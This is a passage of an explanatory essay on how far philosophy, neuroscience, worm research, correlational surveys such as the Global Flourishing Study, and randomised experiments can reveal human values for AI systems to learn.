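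Lewis accepted that his principles could conflict in this way, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that we should interpret a person in the way that works best for his kind as a whole. If one pocket calculator of a mass-produced model is faulty, we still interpret its internal states as we would in the others. Studying other people might therefore show that Martin's brain state is normally a preference for salad. But if several schemes of interpretation do equally well, Lewis says Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes disagree. We could then credit Karl only with the attitudes on which they agree or, more daringly, with all of them. The first option implies that Martin prefers neither lunch, and the second that he prefers each to the other.

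Philosophers disagree about how often this happens. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the view that there can never be one uniquely correct account of what someone means and believes goes back to W. V. Quine. Lewis thought two very different accounts would never both fit all the right principles *perfectly*. If someone proved they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

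### How much does it help to look inside?

The planner-reward result concerns behaviour, but a complete account of motivation would also describe the brain's internal processes. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to discuss this. Alice has three kings and two tens, and can lose to Bob only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants money, has calculated the odds from the cards and expects to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his confidence that his hand is strong, and hope to flatter him by losing.

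Alice's call fits both explanations, but her thinking would differ. One version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* half. Anyone who could read her thoughts as a computer program, with steps named "estimate from cards" or "estimate from Bob", would know which Alice was playing. But they would be relying heavily on those names, which the steps in a brain don't have.

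In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes knowing what a system does, knowing its internal mechanism, and knowing what the parts of the mechanism mean. Looking for the simplest explanation is a good way to infer the mechanism from behaviour, but a poor way to infer what its parts mean, because we can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or apply one of them to nearly the whole system, without changing how anything works. He says we therefore have to add assumptions, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that people who go red and shout are angry. One reader suggested that there may be no part of the mechanism to label. Preferences might be a summary that onlookers make of many parts at once, just as a company's reputation isn't located in any one part of the company.

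These assumptions need not be controversial. Suppose researchers find that a group of cells in Martin's brain fires faster for cake than for salad, and that he reaches for whichever option makes them fire faster. This is evidence that he isn't choosing cake out of ordinary habit, which wouldn't involve comparing the two. The firing could still mean "bad" rather than "good", if Martin tends to reach for the option he thinks is worse. But the same cells may also fire when he is thirsty and gets a drink, and stop firing when he burns his hand. Anyone who accepts that people generally like a drink when they are thirsty and dislike burns can then rule out the possibility that Martin prefers salad but reaches for cake. Brain science and a few platitudes can therefore tell us much more about what someone values than behaviour alone. They help less if the brain contains more than one signal that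 we might reasonably call a preference.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge's experiments suggest that the brain contains more than one kind of valuing. To measure pleasure in rats, he used a test that doesn't depend on their choosing to eat. Experimenters run sugar water into a rat's mouth through a tube and film its face. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes a recent version in which a rat received one millilitre over a minute while a camera recorded it at 30 frames a second. Rhythmic or sideways tongue movements and licking of the paws count as "liking". According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the amount a rat eats is a less direct measure, because a rat has to be motivated to approach food before it can eat any.

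In the 1980s most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Terry Robinson and Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed this too, until experiments on taste changed their minds. In one set, they used a toxin to destroy up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But when sugar reached their tongues, they still made the faces that rats normally make when they taste it.

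Later, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their brain cells by 70 per cent. These mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they set off sooner, stopped less often and were harder to distract. Yet their faces showed no more "liking" for sugar than those of other mice. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes a study in which mice without dopamine showed the reverse pattern. If caffeine got them moving, they could like food and learn where it was, but they needed dopamine to seek it.

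Berridge and Mike Robinson (a different Robinson) showed that wanting can change before liking does. They gave rats a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a metal lever appeared in the cage, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deprive the rats of sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found that salt disgusting. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains this by supposing that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is from both what the animal has learned and the current state of its body.

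Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, reports that reducing dopamine activity with drugs or diet lowered people's reported desire for more food, cocaine or heroin, but not their ratings of how pleasant they found them. However, the review treats such cases as exceptions. It suggests that wanting normally works by changing how rewarding a thing is, and that one changes without the other mainly when drugs or addiction interfere with the dopamine system.

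Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does. Rats on dopamine-blocking drugs lick sugar water in shorter bursts, as they do when the sugar is diluted. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* takes this as a sign that they enjoy it less, which conflicts with the evidence from their facial expressions. *Putting desire on a budget* argues that dopamine mostly affects how hard an animal will work. When food takes no effort to get, changing an animal's dopamine doesn't change which food it prefers. If that is right, "wanting" in these experiments may be closer to a willingness to work for something than to a preference for it. But an animal's effort would still be an unreliable guide to its pleasure.

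Suppose Martin's dopamine system drives him to choose cake every day, although he hardly enjoys it and gets more pleasure from salad on the rare days when the cake has run out. A complete description of his brain would contain both facts. A reward function based on what he wants would favour cake, while one based on what he likes would favour salad. Sotala faces this choice when he defines human values for AI systems to learn, and he chooses liking. He thinks things people want without liking are closer to compulsions. He calls this an intuition and a preliminary conjecture.

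His intuition is appealing for an addict, but the salt-deprived rats make it less attractive as a general rule. Everything they remembered about the salt was unpleasant, but they needed it, and rats in that state like salt once they taste it. When the lever appeared, their wanting predicted what they were about to enjoy better than their past disliking did. So a theorist who sided with liking over wanting would have to include pleasures that Martin hasn't had yet, which brings back the problem of forecasting what he would feel.

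### A program for finding values

Suppose we had a complete causal model of Martin's brain and unlimited computing power. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project starts from this assumption and sets out, in computer code, how an AI could work out people's values. The AI first attributes beliefs and values to a brain in two stages:

1. It looks for a decision procedure, stated in terms of beliefs and preferences, that matches the causal structure of the brain, gives a compact description of the person's behaviour, and is as charitable as possible. Charity here means portraying the person as coherent and as reasonably good at pursuing their aims.
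2. It works out what those beliefs and preferences are about. The simplest mental states refer only to the person's own sensations. More complicated ones combine these by logic and causation, so that a thought about cake might be a thought about whatever causes certain sights and tastes.

This plan avoids the planner-reward result because it starts with a normative assumption. It also requires an interpretation of Martin to match the causal structure of his brain. If his brain compares cake with salad, that requirement counts against interpreting him as a creature of habit. Interpreting him as an anti-rational salad-lover might match the structure and be just as compact, but the principle of charity rules out this interpretation.

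The AI then estimates the values Martin would reach if he made better decisions, by his own standards, about what to value. It simulates many ways his thinking might continue and combines the results, giving more weight to those that satisfy his standards without distorting his values through unrelated influences such as bias or association. Ku prefers this to handing the problem to emulated people, who would bring their prejudices as well as their reasoning.

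One critic replied that one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a change in values is a distortion if the person's own higher standards didn't produce it. That rule is clear, but it is one way of idealising a person's values, and other ways can give different results. Another critic worried that people's basic standards may leave most of their moral views open, and that status-seeking and circumstances decide the rest. Ku agreed that such influences are common but thinks the program could set them aside and follow only the correct reasoning. But if Martin's standards leave open whether health matters more than pleasure, there may be no correct reasoning on that point to follow.

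The critic also objected to the idea of the best explanation. A being that could track every particle in Martin's brain would predict his lunch without mentioning beliefs or preferences, so the critic asked for whom mentioning them makes the explanation better. Ku holds that physical states are beliefs and preferences if they play the right role. The critic answered with the example of two thermostats that contain the same metal spring, one connected to a heater and the other to an air conditioner. Nobody could tell what either thermostat was for by examining the spring. Ku replies that human thoughts, unlike springs, contain descriptions of the outside world. This seems a good reply about Martin's thoughts of cake, but it works less well for whatever makes him reach for the cake without thinking.

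Ku wrote the program for an infinitely powerful computer, so nobody could run it as written, and at one point only about 42 per cent of its procedures had automated tests. It is useful because it shows how much work would remain after we had a complete model of the brain. Even with all the physical facts and unlimited computing power, Ku had to specify how charitable to be and which changes of mind to count as distortions.

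### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be an easier case than Martin. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known how they connect since 1986. The first step of Porter's plan, in *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, was to find out how the worm makes decisions.

A map of which neurons connect to each other does not completely describe a brain. In a simple model, a neuron fires if the signals reaching it add up to more than some threshold, and stronger connections add more to the total. *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* explains that researchers therefore need to know the strength of every connection and the threshold of every neuron, and had found no way to measure these in a living worm. One team had a computer search for plausible values instead.

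In *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson* (2019–20), Larson, who co-founded a project to simulate the worm, told Open Philanthropy that no model yet captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does, partly because scientists were only just becoming able to measure its activity well enough. A very simple artificial network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but it has to be retrained before it can make the worm crawl backwards. This is a serious shortcoming for Porter's purposes, because much of what a worm has to decide is when to turn round.

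Some scientists go further. One worm researcher wrote that a map of connections can't be enough to simulate a nervous system, let alone copy one. *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* objects that failing to simulate a worm so far doesn't show that it is impossible. Hayworth is right, but researchers have had the worm's complete wiring diagram for more than thirty years without simulating the worm, so we should be cautious about how quickly anyone will obtain a complete account of human motivation.

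Researchers have learned something about what worms prefer without simulating a whole worm. *Neuronal analysis of value-based decision making in C. elegans* describes an experiment where worms chose between better and worse kinds of food at various concentrations. Their choices were 100 per cent transitive, so worms that took A over B and B over C also took A over C. The experimenters conclude that worms choose according to value. They also found that a single smell neuron, already known to respond when food disappears, responds when good food gives way to poorer food. Worms need this neuron to choose normally.

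This is progress on the first step of Porter's plan, and it supports his view that people can study decisions directly. But the planner-reward result applies to worms too. A worm that always chose the food it valued least would also make perfectly transitive choices. We don't take this possibility seriously, because the food worms choose generally keeps them alive, and we assume staying alive is good for a worm. If worms turned out to prefer bacteria that shortened their lives, Porter's engineers would have to choose between satisfying the worms and keeping them alive, without being able to ask the worms which they would rather have.

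## How far can correlational research take a theory of human nature?

Psychologists can ask people which life they would rather have, and they have asked a great many. People who say they have good friends, for example, tend to say they are satisfied with their lives. A complete account of motivation would have to explain patterns like this one, so collecting them seems a sensible way to begin. How far this approach can go depends on what we can infer about people from patterns in their answers.

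The usual measure of such a pattern is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Researchers express each person's two scores as distances from the average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation). They multiply the two distances together and average the results over everybody. Suppose friendship and life satisfaction correlate at 0.3, and satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If a woman's friendships are one standard deviation better than average, the best straight-line guess is that she is 0.6 points more satisfied than average. That helps if we want to guess how satisfied a stranger is. It doesn't tell us that a new friend would make her more satisfied, because there are other ways to get the same correlation:

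- *Confounding*: something else produces both. A cheerful temperament makes it easier to keep friends and also easier to be content.
- *Reverse causation*: satisfaction brings friends, because people prefer the company of someone who isn't miserable.
- *Selection*: the people who end up in the data differ from the people who don't.

Selection can create a correlation between unrelated variables. In a hypothetical town of 400 people, friendship and satisfaction are unrelated: 100 people have friends and are satisfied, 100 have friends but are dissatisfied, 100 are satisfied without friends, and 100 have neither friends nor satisfaction. Everyone answers a survey except 80 people in the last group. Among those who answer, 50 per cent of people with friends are satisfied, compared with 83 per cent of people without friends, so friendship appears to make people less satisfied.

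Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing people who are alike in other ways, such as temperament. But they can only do this for traits and circumstances they have measured, and they can also adjust for too much. If friends make people satisfied by making them less lonely, comparing equally lonely people will hide the benefit.

### Cronbach's two disciplines

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by changing people's circumstances and observing the consequences. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1957) complained that the psychologists who did this had grown far apart from correlational psychologists, who study the differences that already exist between individuals, groups and species. Experimenters counted differences between people in the same treatment as error, while correlational psychologists wanted everyone to get the same treatment so that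 only the differences between people remained. When American psychologists rated the great figures of their field, those who rated experimenters higher tended to rate scientists who used correlational methods lower (the correlation was −0.80).

Cronbach, himself a correlational psychologist, accepted that experiments support more confident claims about causes, but pointed out that correlational research can study what people haven't learned to control or never could. No one can give Ruth a different childhood to see how she turns out. He also thought that a Newton or a Darwin could work correlations into a substantial theory, though he admitted that his colleagues were much better at analysing data than at explaining it. He wanted the two disciplines to combine so that psychologists could find out which treatments suit which people. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*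 (1975), he reported that such research was flourishing.

A science can make progress without experiments, as Newton's example shows. Astronomers couldn't move the planets, but they could test his theory because it predicted where each planet would be on a given night. Theories in psychology seldom make such exact predictions.

### Meehl's crud factor

A typical theory in psychology predicts only that two things will be correlated. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, argued that ten influences distort tests of such weak predictions. These influences are usually large, vary from study to study, and push in opposite directions, so readers may learn almost nothing from a review of the research on a theory about whether the theory is true.

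One of these influences is what Meehl called the crud factor, the tendency of nearly everything in psychology to correlate with nearly everything else. *"All nulls are false!" Huh?* (2024), a blog post on a book by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, describes a 1966 University of Minnesota survey of topics including attitudes to school, leisure activities, educational plans and parents' occupations. All of them correlated, often weakly, but the correlations were statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since parents' jobs affect how much money a family has, money affects how teenagers spend their weekends, and both affect whether teenagers expect to go to college.

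A correlation is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large in a sample of that size. As a rough rule, it has to be greater than 2 divided by the square root of the number of people. That threshold is 0.2 with 100 people, but with 200,000 it is about 0.0045, which is far too small to matter. So in a very large sample, researchers will find a significant correlation between almost any two things they ask about.

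A significant correlation in the predicted direction is weak evidence for a theory. Suppose a theory predicts that people with more friends are more satisfied. In a large enough sample, the correlation will almost certainly be significant, whether positive or negative. If we drew the theory's two topics out of a hat and tossed a coin for the direction, we would therefore have about an even chance of being right. Recruiting more people makes a false theory more likely to pass. A more exact prediction is less likely to succeed by chance. If correlations of this sort are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, a false theory that predicted a value between 0.20 and 0.22 would succeed only about one time in thirty.

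The correlations that Meehl described are real, and a strong one needs an explanation. But a correlation between friendship and satisfaction is by itself very weak evidence for any particular theory of why people want friends. A precise theory would have to pass much harder tests, because it has to give correct numbers for individuals in new situations.

### Between people and within one person

Even a strong correlation may describe none of the people it came from. Suppose Ruth, Leila and Owen record how many hours they spend in company each day and rate their happiness from 0 to 10. Owen, who spends all day talking to customers, is usually the happiest of the three. But on days with more company than usual, each of them is less happy:

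| | Usual hours of company | Usual happiness | Happiness with one hour less | Happiness with one hour more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Leila | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Owen | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

Across their averages, each extra hour of company goes with two-thirds of a point more happiness, and the correlation is 1. With all nine days pooled, it is 0.84. But in Ruth's own records, her happiness falls by half a point for each extra hour. If that continued, spending three more hours a day with people, as Leila does, would take her from 4 to 2.5. A researcher relying on the averages might tell her that the same change would raise her happiness by two points.

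The daily records don't show what Ruth should do either. She may look for company on days when she already feels low, which would be reverse causation again. A year of steady friendship might also benefit her in ways that an extra hour of company on one day doesn't. A complete account of motivation would have to explain both why some people are happier than others, which the comparison between people measures, and why each person is happier at some times than at others, which the daily records track.

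The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that researchers can safely infer patterns within a person from patterns across people, or the reverse, only if the processes involved are ergodic. Roughly, this requires that the same process operates in everyone and that its statistical properties stay the same over time. A gas in a sealed box may come close to meeting these conditions, but people don't, because they differ from one another and change as they grow up and learn.

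Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, examined how much this matters in practice. As Discover noted, earlier warnings had mostly relied on hypothetical or contrived examples, like the one about Ruth. Fisher and colleagues used data from six studies that had measured the same people many times. They calculated correlations across people and within each person over time, and found that the variance in the results was up to four times larger for individuals than for groups.

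Suppose the correlation between company and happiness averages 0.3, whether researchers study groups or individuals, and the results follow a bell curve. If the group results have a standard deviation of 0.1, hardly any of them will be below zero. If the individual results have four times the variance, their standard deviation is 0.2, and about one person in fifteen has a negative correlation. These people tend to be less happy when they have more company, although almost every study of groups would find the opposite.

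Experiments and brain research also have this problem. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* points out that experimenters often report that "participants" judged one act to be worse than another without saying how many of them did. According to *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience*, much brain research relies on group averages and comparisons between people, although many of the theories it is meant to test concern processes inside one person. A theory of Ruth's motivation has to be correct about Ruth's brain, which a group average may not describe.

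Researchers could try sorting people into groups whose members work in the same way. This is a good idea if only a few differences matter, but ten yes-or-no differences divide people into 1,024 groups, and twenty into more than a million. The alternative is to collect long records from each person, as Fisher's six studies did on a small scale.

### The Global Flourishing Study

The largest current attempt to study flourishing directly is the Global Flourishing Study, led by researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, describe its first results. The polling company Gallup surveyed 202,898 adults in 21 countries and Hong Kong, mostly in 2023, and aimed for a nationally representative sample in each place. The samples ranged from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. The study's main index of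 flourishing is the average of twelve questions, each with an answer from 0 to 10:

| Domain | What the two questions ask about |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy the person usually feels |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether the things they do are worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can give up happiness now for more later |
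| Relationships | Whether they are content with their friendships; whether their relationships are as satisfying as they want |
| Financial stability | Worry about living expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

Indonesia had the highest average, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. The United States scored 7.11 and the United Kingdom 6.79. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because countries may differ in how people understand the questions or use the scale.

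Some patterns appeared almost everywhere, but their size varied widely. People with jobs scored 1.50 points higher than unemployed people in the United States but only 0.09 points higher in Kenya. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but 0.39 points lower in India and 0.35 points lower in Tanzania. A general law about how work or marriage affects human beings, if based only on the United States, would fit these other countries badly.

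The researchers also found that adults who reported physical or sexual abuse in childhood scored 0.34 points lower on flourishing, after adjusting for other childhood circumstances. They calculated that a hidden confounder could explain this away only if it were linked with both abuse and lower flourishing by a risk ratio of about 1.74, beyond everything they had measured. That rules out weak confounders, but a stronger one, such as a parent's inherited mental illness, might be enough. Unhappy adults may also remember their childhoods as worse than they were, though the researchers say this effect would have to be strong to account for the whole result. Surprisingly, adults who reported abuse also volunteered more and gave more to charity, although they scored lower on showing love and care for others.

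### What can the later waves show?

Gallup is surveying the same people again each year until 2027. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, explain how they will use the repeated answers. With the first three waves, for instance, they can test whether people whose friendships improved between 2023 and 2024 were more satisfied in 2025 than people who started out in similar circumstances but whose friendships didn't improve. This is much better evidence than a single survey, because satisfaction in 2025 can't have caused a change in friendship the year before, and the researchers can take account of how satisfied people were at the start.

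The design can't rule out the possibility that something else that happened between surveys explains a result. A woman who moved to a livelier town in 2024 might make friends and also enjoy her new job, and researchers would attribute the job's effect to her friends. Annual surveys can't show how anyone's happiness changes from day to day, so they wouldn't detect the pattern in Ruth's diary. Most of the study's topics have only one question each, so a badly worded question would give misleading results in every country.

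People also drop out, which can distort the results in the same way as the closed doors in the imaginary town. In *Panel Attrition, Data Imputation and Age Patterns in Subjective Ill-being*, Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2026) found that many participants had left by the second wave, and that young people were the most likely to leave, especially those who had first answered online. After allowing for the losses in three ways, they found that unhappiness fell with age in both waves. Researchers who analysed the second wave without any adjustment would have missed this pattern.

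Repeated surveys can help separate the effects of age from those of generation. Earlier research, mostly on life satisfaction, had suggested a U-shaped pattern in which middle-aged people were the least satisfied. In the 2023 data, average flourishing across all the countries was flat from age 18 to 49 and then rose. Life may get better after 50, or people born around 2000 may be having a harder time than earlier generations did and may continue to. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, but following the same people for long enough might.

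VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that no single hypothesis guided the design. Their papers typically take one topic, such as purpose in life, and relate it to more than fifty outcomes in each of 23 places, which gives over a thousand results. They register their analyses in advance, so nobody can choose a method for the answer it gives. That protects against flukes and wishful thinking, but it doesn't remove the crud factor, because the correlations behind it are real. Somebody still has to propose a theory that predicts how large the effects should be, and for whom.

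### Which human beings?

A theory of human motivation also has to cover people whom researchers rarely study. Psychologists often call their usual participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and research on well-being is also biased towards them. VanderWeele and colleagues designed their study partly to correct this bias, and their results from India, Tanzania and Kenya show why including other populations matters.

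They only partly succeeded. The study includes no low-income countries, and its countries seem to be somewhat better off than the rest of the world. In a separate 2023 Gallup poll, people in these countries rated their lives at 5.91 on average, compared with 5.60 across 142 countries. Most of the core research team work at Western institutions, and they accept that Western perspectives still shape the questions. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped fund the study, has called for more research in places that are neither Western nor wealthy.

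Even a perfect sample of everyone alive would leave out the dead and the unborn. If the link between age and well-being can change within a few years, other apparent facts about human nature may be facts about the early twenty-first century. Historians can help with the past, but a complete account of motivation would also have to cover how people would respond to conditions nobody has yet lived in, which correlational research can't show.

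### Who chose the domains?

VanderWeele says in a Baylor University press release that "the question is no longer whether flourishing can be measured". But people have to decide what counts as flourishing before they can measure it, and the study's designers decided this before they had any of its data. VanderWeele proposed the domains in a 2017 paper, planning for the study began in 2018, and most of the first answers came in 2023.

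According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, VanderWeele chose the five main domains because nearly everyone wants them and people seek each of them for its own sake. He added financial stability because it may help people keep the other goods. A survey could test whether people want these things for their own sake, but not whether that makes them part of flourishing. Hedonists would say that friendship and character matter only for the pleasure they bring. Desire theorists would ask why the list leaves out things that only a few people want, such as playing the cello for a living.

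Correlations between survey answers don't help to settle what counts as part of flourishing. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* found that the answers to twelve questions mostly go together, though how closely varies a great deal from country to country. If the researchers had found instead that people with a strong sense of purpose were usually less happy, they could have concluded either that purpose isn't part of flourishing or that two parts of flourishing conflict, and the data would have fit both.

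In Cronbach's account of psychological testing, a test of anxiety is good if its scores match the predictions of the theory that defines anxiety. To check a flourishing questionnaire in the same way, we would need a theory that defines flourishing, but that theory is what we hoped to get from the research.

The economist David Blanchflower has argued that many of the study's variables basically measure the same thing, so two or three would be enough. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that the variables often behave differently. For example, people in richer countries tend to rate their lives more highly but report less meaning, which is a good reason to keep the questions separate. Even if two answers always rose and fell together, that would only mean that one could predict the other. They could still measure different things, just as height and arm length are different even though tall people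 have long arms.

Someone also has to decide how much each domain counts. Suppose Ruth scores 5 for happiness, 7 for health, 9 for meaning, 8 for character, 3 for relationships and 8 for financial stability. Her average is 6.67. If she spent more time with friends and less on research, her happiness and relationships might both rise to 6, while meaning fell to 6. Her average would then be 6.83, so Martin could say she was flourishing more. Leila could reply that meaning should count double, in which case Ruth's average would instead fall from 7.00 to 6.71. The study describes its index as just an average, and as somewhat arbitrary. It also takes no position on whether money is part of well-being or only a cause of it. Including the financial questions moves India from twelfth to nineteenth out of 22.

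Lists like this already influence how people judge AI systems. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) adopted VanderWeele's six domains for a benchmark directed by the company Gloo. The researchers put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and used other language models to mark the open-ended answers. The best models scored 72 out of 100.

Hilliard and colleagues also added a seventh domain, faith and spirituality, because research by the Barna Group had found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more broadly. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it, and the correlation is compatible with either view. Similarly, the Global Flourishing Study found that people who attended services more than once a week averaged 7.67, against 6.86 for those who never did. But it also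 found that employed people averaged 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51, and neither team has made employment a separate domain. Faith was among the domains in which the language models did worst. They may have been serving their users badly, or faith may not belong among the domains.

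## What can experiments add?

The surest way to learn whether company would make lonely people happier is to give it to some of them at random and compare them with the rest. Suppose 800 people who live alone volunteer for a study, and a researcher tosses a coin for each. Those who get heads receive a free place at a weekly supper club, and the others receive nothing. Temperament, health and childhood do not affect the coin toss, so the two groups will be much alike in these and in things nobody thought to measure. If the supper club group is happier than the other group a year later, by more than chance would explain, the researcher can conclude that the suppers caused the difference.

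### An average effect

The suppers' effect on a person is the difference between how happy that person would be with them and how happy the same person would be without them. Nobody ever observes both, because each person either goes to the suppers or doesn't. But random assignment lets the researcher estimate the average effect by subtracting one group's average happiness from the other's. That estimate is for these volunteers, at these suppers, compared with getting nothing.

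Suppose half the people without suppers score 4 out of 10 for happiness and half score 6, while half the diners score 5 and half score 7. The suppers have raised the average from 5 to 6, but they could have done so in at least two ways:

| | People who would score 4 without suppers | People who would score 6 without suppers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | Score 5, a gain of 1 | Score 7, a gain of 1 |
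| Some gain and others lose | Score 7, a gain of 3 | Score 5, a loss of 1 |

The researcher would see the same results in both cases, even though the suppers make half the diners less happy in the second. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* points out that recruiting more people wouldn't help.

Measuring everyone's happiness beforehand would help. If the diners who started at 4 mostly finished at 7, the second explanation would look more likely. Researchers can also experiment on one person at a time. Ruth's diary seemed to suggest that company lowers her mood. To test this, she could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to have lunch with a colleague, then compare the two kinds of day after a few months. This works for effects that fade by the next morning, but Ruth couldn't use it to measure the effect of a year of friendship.

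### Which happiness strategies survive?

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on becoming happier. In 2023 Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn reviewed the evidence for the five strategies that the press most often recommends: expressing gratitude, being more sociable, exercising, meditating and spending time in nature (Science Media Centre Spain, *The five strategies to increase happiness most often reported in the media*). They looked for studies that had enough participants or were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plan of analysis in advance.

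Only 57 papers met the criteria, according to LAist. In Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness*, Dunn says that 95 per cent of the studies of meditation, exercise and nature had too few participants to be trusted by today's standards. Twelve exercise studies were large enough, but none was preregistered. Five of them found that people felt happier after a single bout of exercise, but only compared with dull activities such as sitting in silence or watching a documentary on bookbinding. The difference may therefore reflect a lift from exercise or a drop in mood from the dull activities. The evidence for nature was thinner still, with four large enough experiments in its favour and no preregistered ones.

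In a second review, Folk and Dunn included only preregistered experiments. They found surprisingly little support for random acts of kindness, but more encouraging results for being more sociable. LAist reports that combining several strategies may also work.

Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist at Oxford, was not worried by the first review. He told the Science Media Centre that preregistration doesn't make a bad study good, and that researchers have ways to combine small studies. He is right on both points, and a lack of good evidence for exercise doesn't show that it is ineffective. But combining small studies gives a fair answer only if the disappointing ones were published too. Otherwise, the combined estimate will be too high.

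### A thousand dollars a month

Money is easier to assign than exercise, because nearly everyone accepts it. Vivalt, Rhodes and several colleagues studied a trial in which 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Ms. Magazine's *The Results of the Biggest Study on Guaranteed Income Programs* describes the participants as aged 21 to 40, living in Illinois and Texas, with an average household income of about $30,000. On average, 97 per cent completed the surveys, so dropouts can't have distorted the results much.

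The people who received the larger payments reported higher well-being in the first year, but their scores then returned to the level of the control group. Stress, mental distress and shortage of food also fell significantly in the first year, but the improvement faded in the second and third, according to the research organisation's report, which Futurism quotes.

The obvious explanation is hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to good fortune. But one of the researchers warns in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* that the cause could be "plenty of other things". For example, recipients in the third year knew that the payments would soon stop. Random assignment shows that the money made the difference in the first year, but it doesn't explain why the difference disappeared.

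The scores also don't settle whether the money improved the recipients' lives. OpenResearch, which ran the trial, says recipients had more power to make decisions that suited them, such as moving to another neighbourhood. A desire theorist could count that as a lasting benefit if the recipients got what they wanted. A hedonist would say the benefit had mostly gone by the second year.

Another trial shows how hard such results are to predict. In *How effective is more money*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave 5,243 Americans in poverty a single payment of $2,000, a single payment of $500, or nothing. The larger sum was about two months' income for a typical household. Bank records showed that people spent the money, but surveys after one, six and fifteen weeks found no improvement in their finances, mental state, thinking or physical health. Experts and members of the public, who had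 an incentive to predict accurately, had expected improvements. With a precise theory of motivation, they could have predicted that this payment would fail and that $1,000 a month would help for about a year.

### How many findings hold up?

Researchers can build such a theory only from results that others can replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported that it had repeated 100 psychology studies and got a significant result in only about 36 per cent of them. In the newest large project, which covers the social sciences more widely, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and reported the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. For 49.3 per cent of the papers, the new result was significant and followed the same pattern as the original. Among the 58 psychology papers, the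 figure was 49.0 per cent. Tim Parker, a biologist outside the project, told The New York Times (2026) that the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

The effects also shrank, with the median correlation in psychology falling from 0.29 in the original papers to 0.11 in the repeats. If we treat these as experiments with two equal groups and bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.11 means that the groups' averages differ by about 0.22 standard deviations. A randomly chosen treated person would then score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent under the original correlation. Neither figure would justify much confidence about an individual such as Ruth.

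The effects were bound to shrink somewhat, because the team repeated only positive results, some of which chance had inflated. Small samples are a poor explanation for the failures, since the typical repeat had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. However, the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across the thirteen definitions of success that Tyner and colleagues tried.

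Larger samples and preregistration should produce more reliable findings, so this is mostly a practical limit. But a failed replication doesn't always mean that the first result was a fluke. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as an example. A researcher today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the country where the participants live. The right choice depends on which features of the original mattered, and we would need a theory to identify them.

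### Cronbach's multiplying conditions

Psychologists could look for those features by experiment, but Cronbach explained in 1975 why the search might never end. Suppers might help sociable people but not shy ones. They might help sociable people only if their evenings are free, and even then the effect might depend on who else is at the table. These are interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another, and Cronbach found no reason to expect them to stop at two or three conditions. He also thought that generalisations about people become less accurate as the world changes, and he asked whether social scientists should be trying to reduce behaviour to laws at all.

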